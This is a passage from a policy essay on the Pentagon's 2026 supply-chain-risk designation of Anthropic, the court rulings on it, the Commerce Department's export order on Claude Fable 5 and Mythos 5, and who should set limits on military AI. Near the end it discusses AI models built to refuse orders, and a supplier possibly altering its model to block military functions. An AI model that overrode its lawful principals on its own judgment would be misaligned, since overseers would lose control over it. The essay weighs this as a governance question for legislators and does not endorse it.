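The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Government lawyers stopped relying on that claim after Anthropic showed that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Michael had also emailed Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designation to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

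Judges in Washington were more deferential. In April they refused to suspend the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. They weighed possible financial harm to one company against judicial interference with military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing military functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

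The two courts also drew different conclusions from the fact that nobody fully understands how these models work. Lin noted that the government had admitted Claude was in itself no riskier than any other "black box" model. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that this unpredictability, combined with the government's distrust of the supplier, justified excluding it. On that reasoning, the Pentagon could exclude almost any AI company it had fallen out with.

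The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, while Lin's ruling blocks the much wider boycott. In October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

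The courts probably saved Anthropic from very serious damage. The company gave evidence that the full ban would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government did not rebut it. But the cases were about how the government may treat a supplier that objects to the military using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. No judge ruled on whether the military may use AI in those ways.

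### Contracts and rival suppliers

Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its two limits, so it depended on the Pentagon to keep its word or on somebody to report a breach. Forethought's researchers were right that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms by itself, but it could make refusal extremely expensive. Anthropic could hold out because it had many other customers. A company that sold mainly to the military would have found that much harder.

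The government also benefited from having other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. That deal reportedly included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Amodei was not neutral about a competitor's contract. Whether or not he was right, when several companies sell similar models, one company's refusal cannot prevent a use that another will allow.

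A monopolist's refusal would have been harder for the government to get around, but the government would also have had a stronger reason to compel the company under the Defense Production Act. Because there were several AI companies, Anthropic also had some unexpected allies. Employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief on its side, as did four technology trade associations. A single national AI project would have had no rivals to support it.

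### The order on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had even less opportunity to contest the government's order on Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not quickly establish each user's nationality.

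Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no specific details of the security concern. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts asked the government to reverse the order. By 1 July the White House had cleared both models after a review of their hacking abilities, according to *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026).

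The government has a reasonable defence. Officials who think a new model is dangerous cannot wait months for a trial, and the model's maker has a strong commercial reason to keep selling it. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against political favouritism, which this order did not offer. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the usual rules for court review of agency actions, so Anthropic would have found this order much harder to challenge than the Pentagon's actions.

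The order came while the same administration was fighting Anthropic in court and officials were working out how to use Mythos themselves, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) had reported in May. There is no evidence that the order was a reprisal, but the government published no reasons for it, so nobody outside the government could rule that out.

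Competition protected customers here because they could switch to OpenAI, Google, or Anthropic's older models. It would have protected them much less if the Commerce Department had sent the same letter to every American developer.

### The case for leaving it to elected officials

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that the president and the American people should decide the fate of their armed forces, not "unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, makes the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that courts should review national security decisions and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but he thinks a military cannot plan operations around a vital supplier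 that reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. If the law allows too much surveillance, Congress can change it for every supplier at once. Pettit's theory of domination supports part of this argument, since a company that decides what an army may do has power that the public does not control, however sensible its decisions. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request exceptions to the limits. If that is accurate, officers' objections are understandable.

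The argument justifies finding another supplier, but not ordering every contractor to avoid the company. Lin said the Pentagon was free to switch, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to make switching easier. A limit to "lawful" uses is also weaker than it sounds when the customer writes some of the rules. A 2023 Pentagon directive required human judgment over the use of force by autonomous weapons, but a defense secretary can change it without Congress's approval. American agencies have also bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could turn millions of such records into detailed accounts of people's lives.

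The September ruling has a deeper conflict with the safeguards against coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want military AI that will sometimes refuse an order even when a leader insists it is legal, as a reluctant soldier might. The Washington judges let the Pentagon exclude a supplier partly because it might build refusals into its model. Both worries are legitimate, because a company could use such refusals to impose its own politics on an army, and a president who could remove them all would have the perfectly obedient force that the researchers fear.

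Congress is better placed than either to write the rules on when military AI must refuse. It could debate them in public and apply them to every supplier, so that no company could win a contract by dropping them. Congress could also require several independent groups to test whether the systems comply. But such a law would need judges willing to enforce it against the military in wartime, and the Washington court was reluctant to overrule the Pentagon even on its choice of software.
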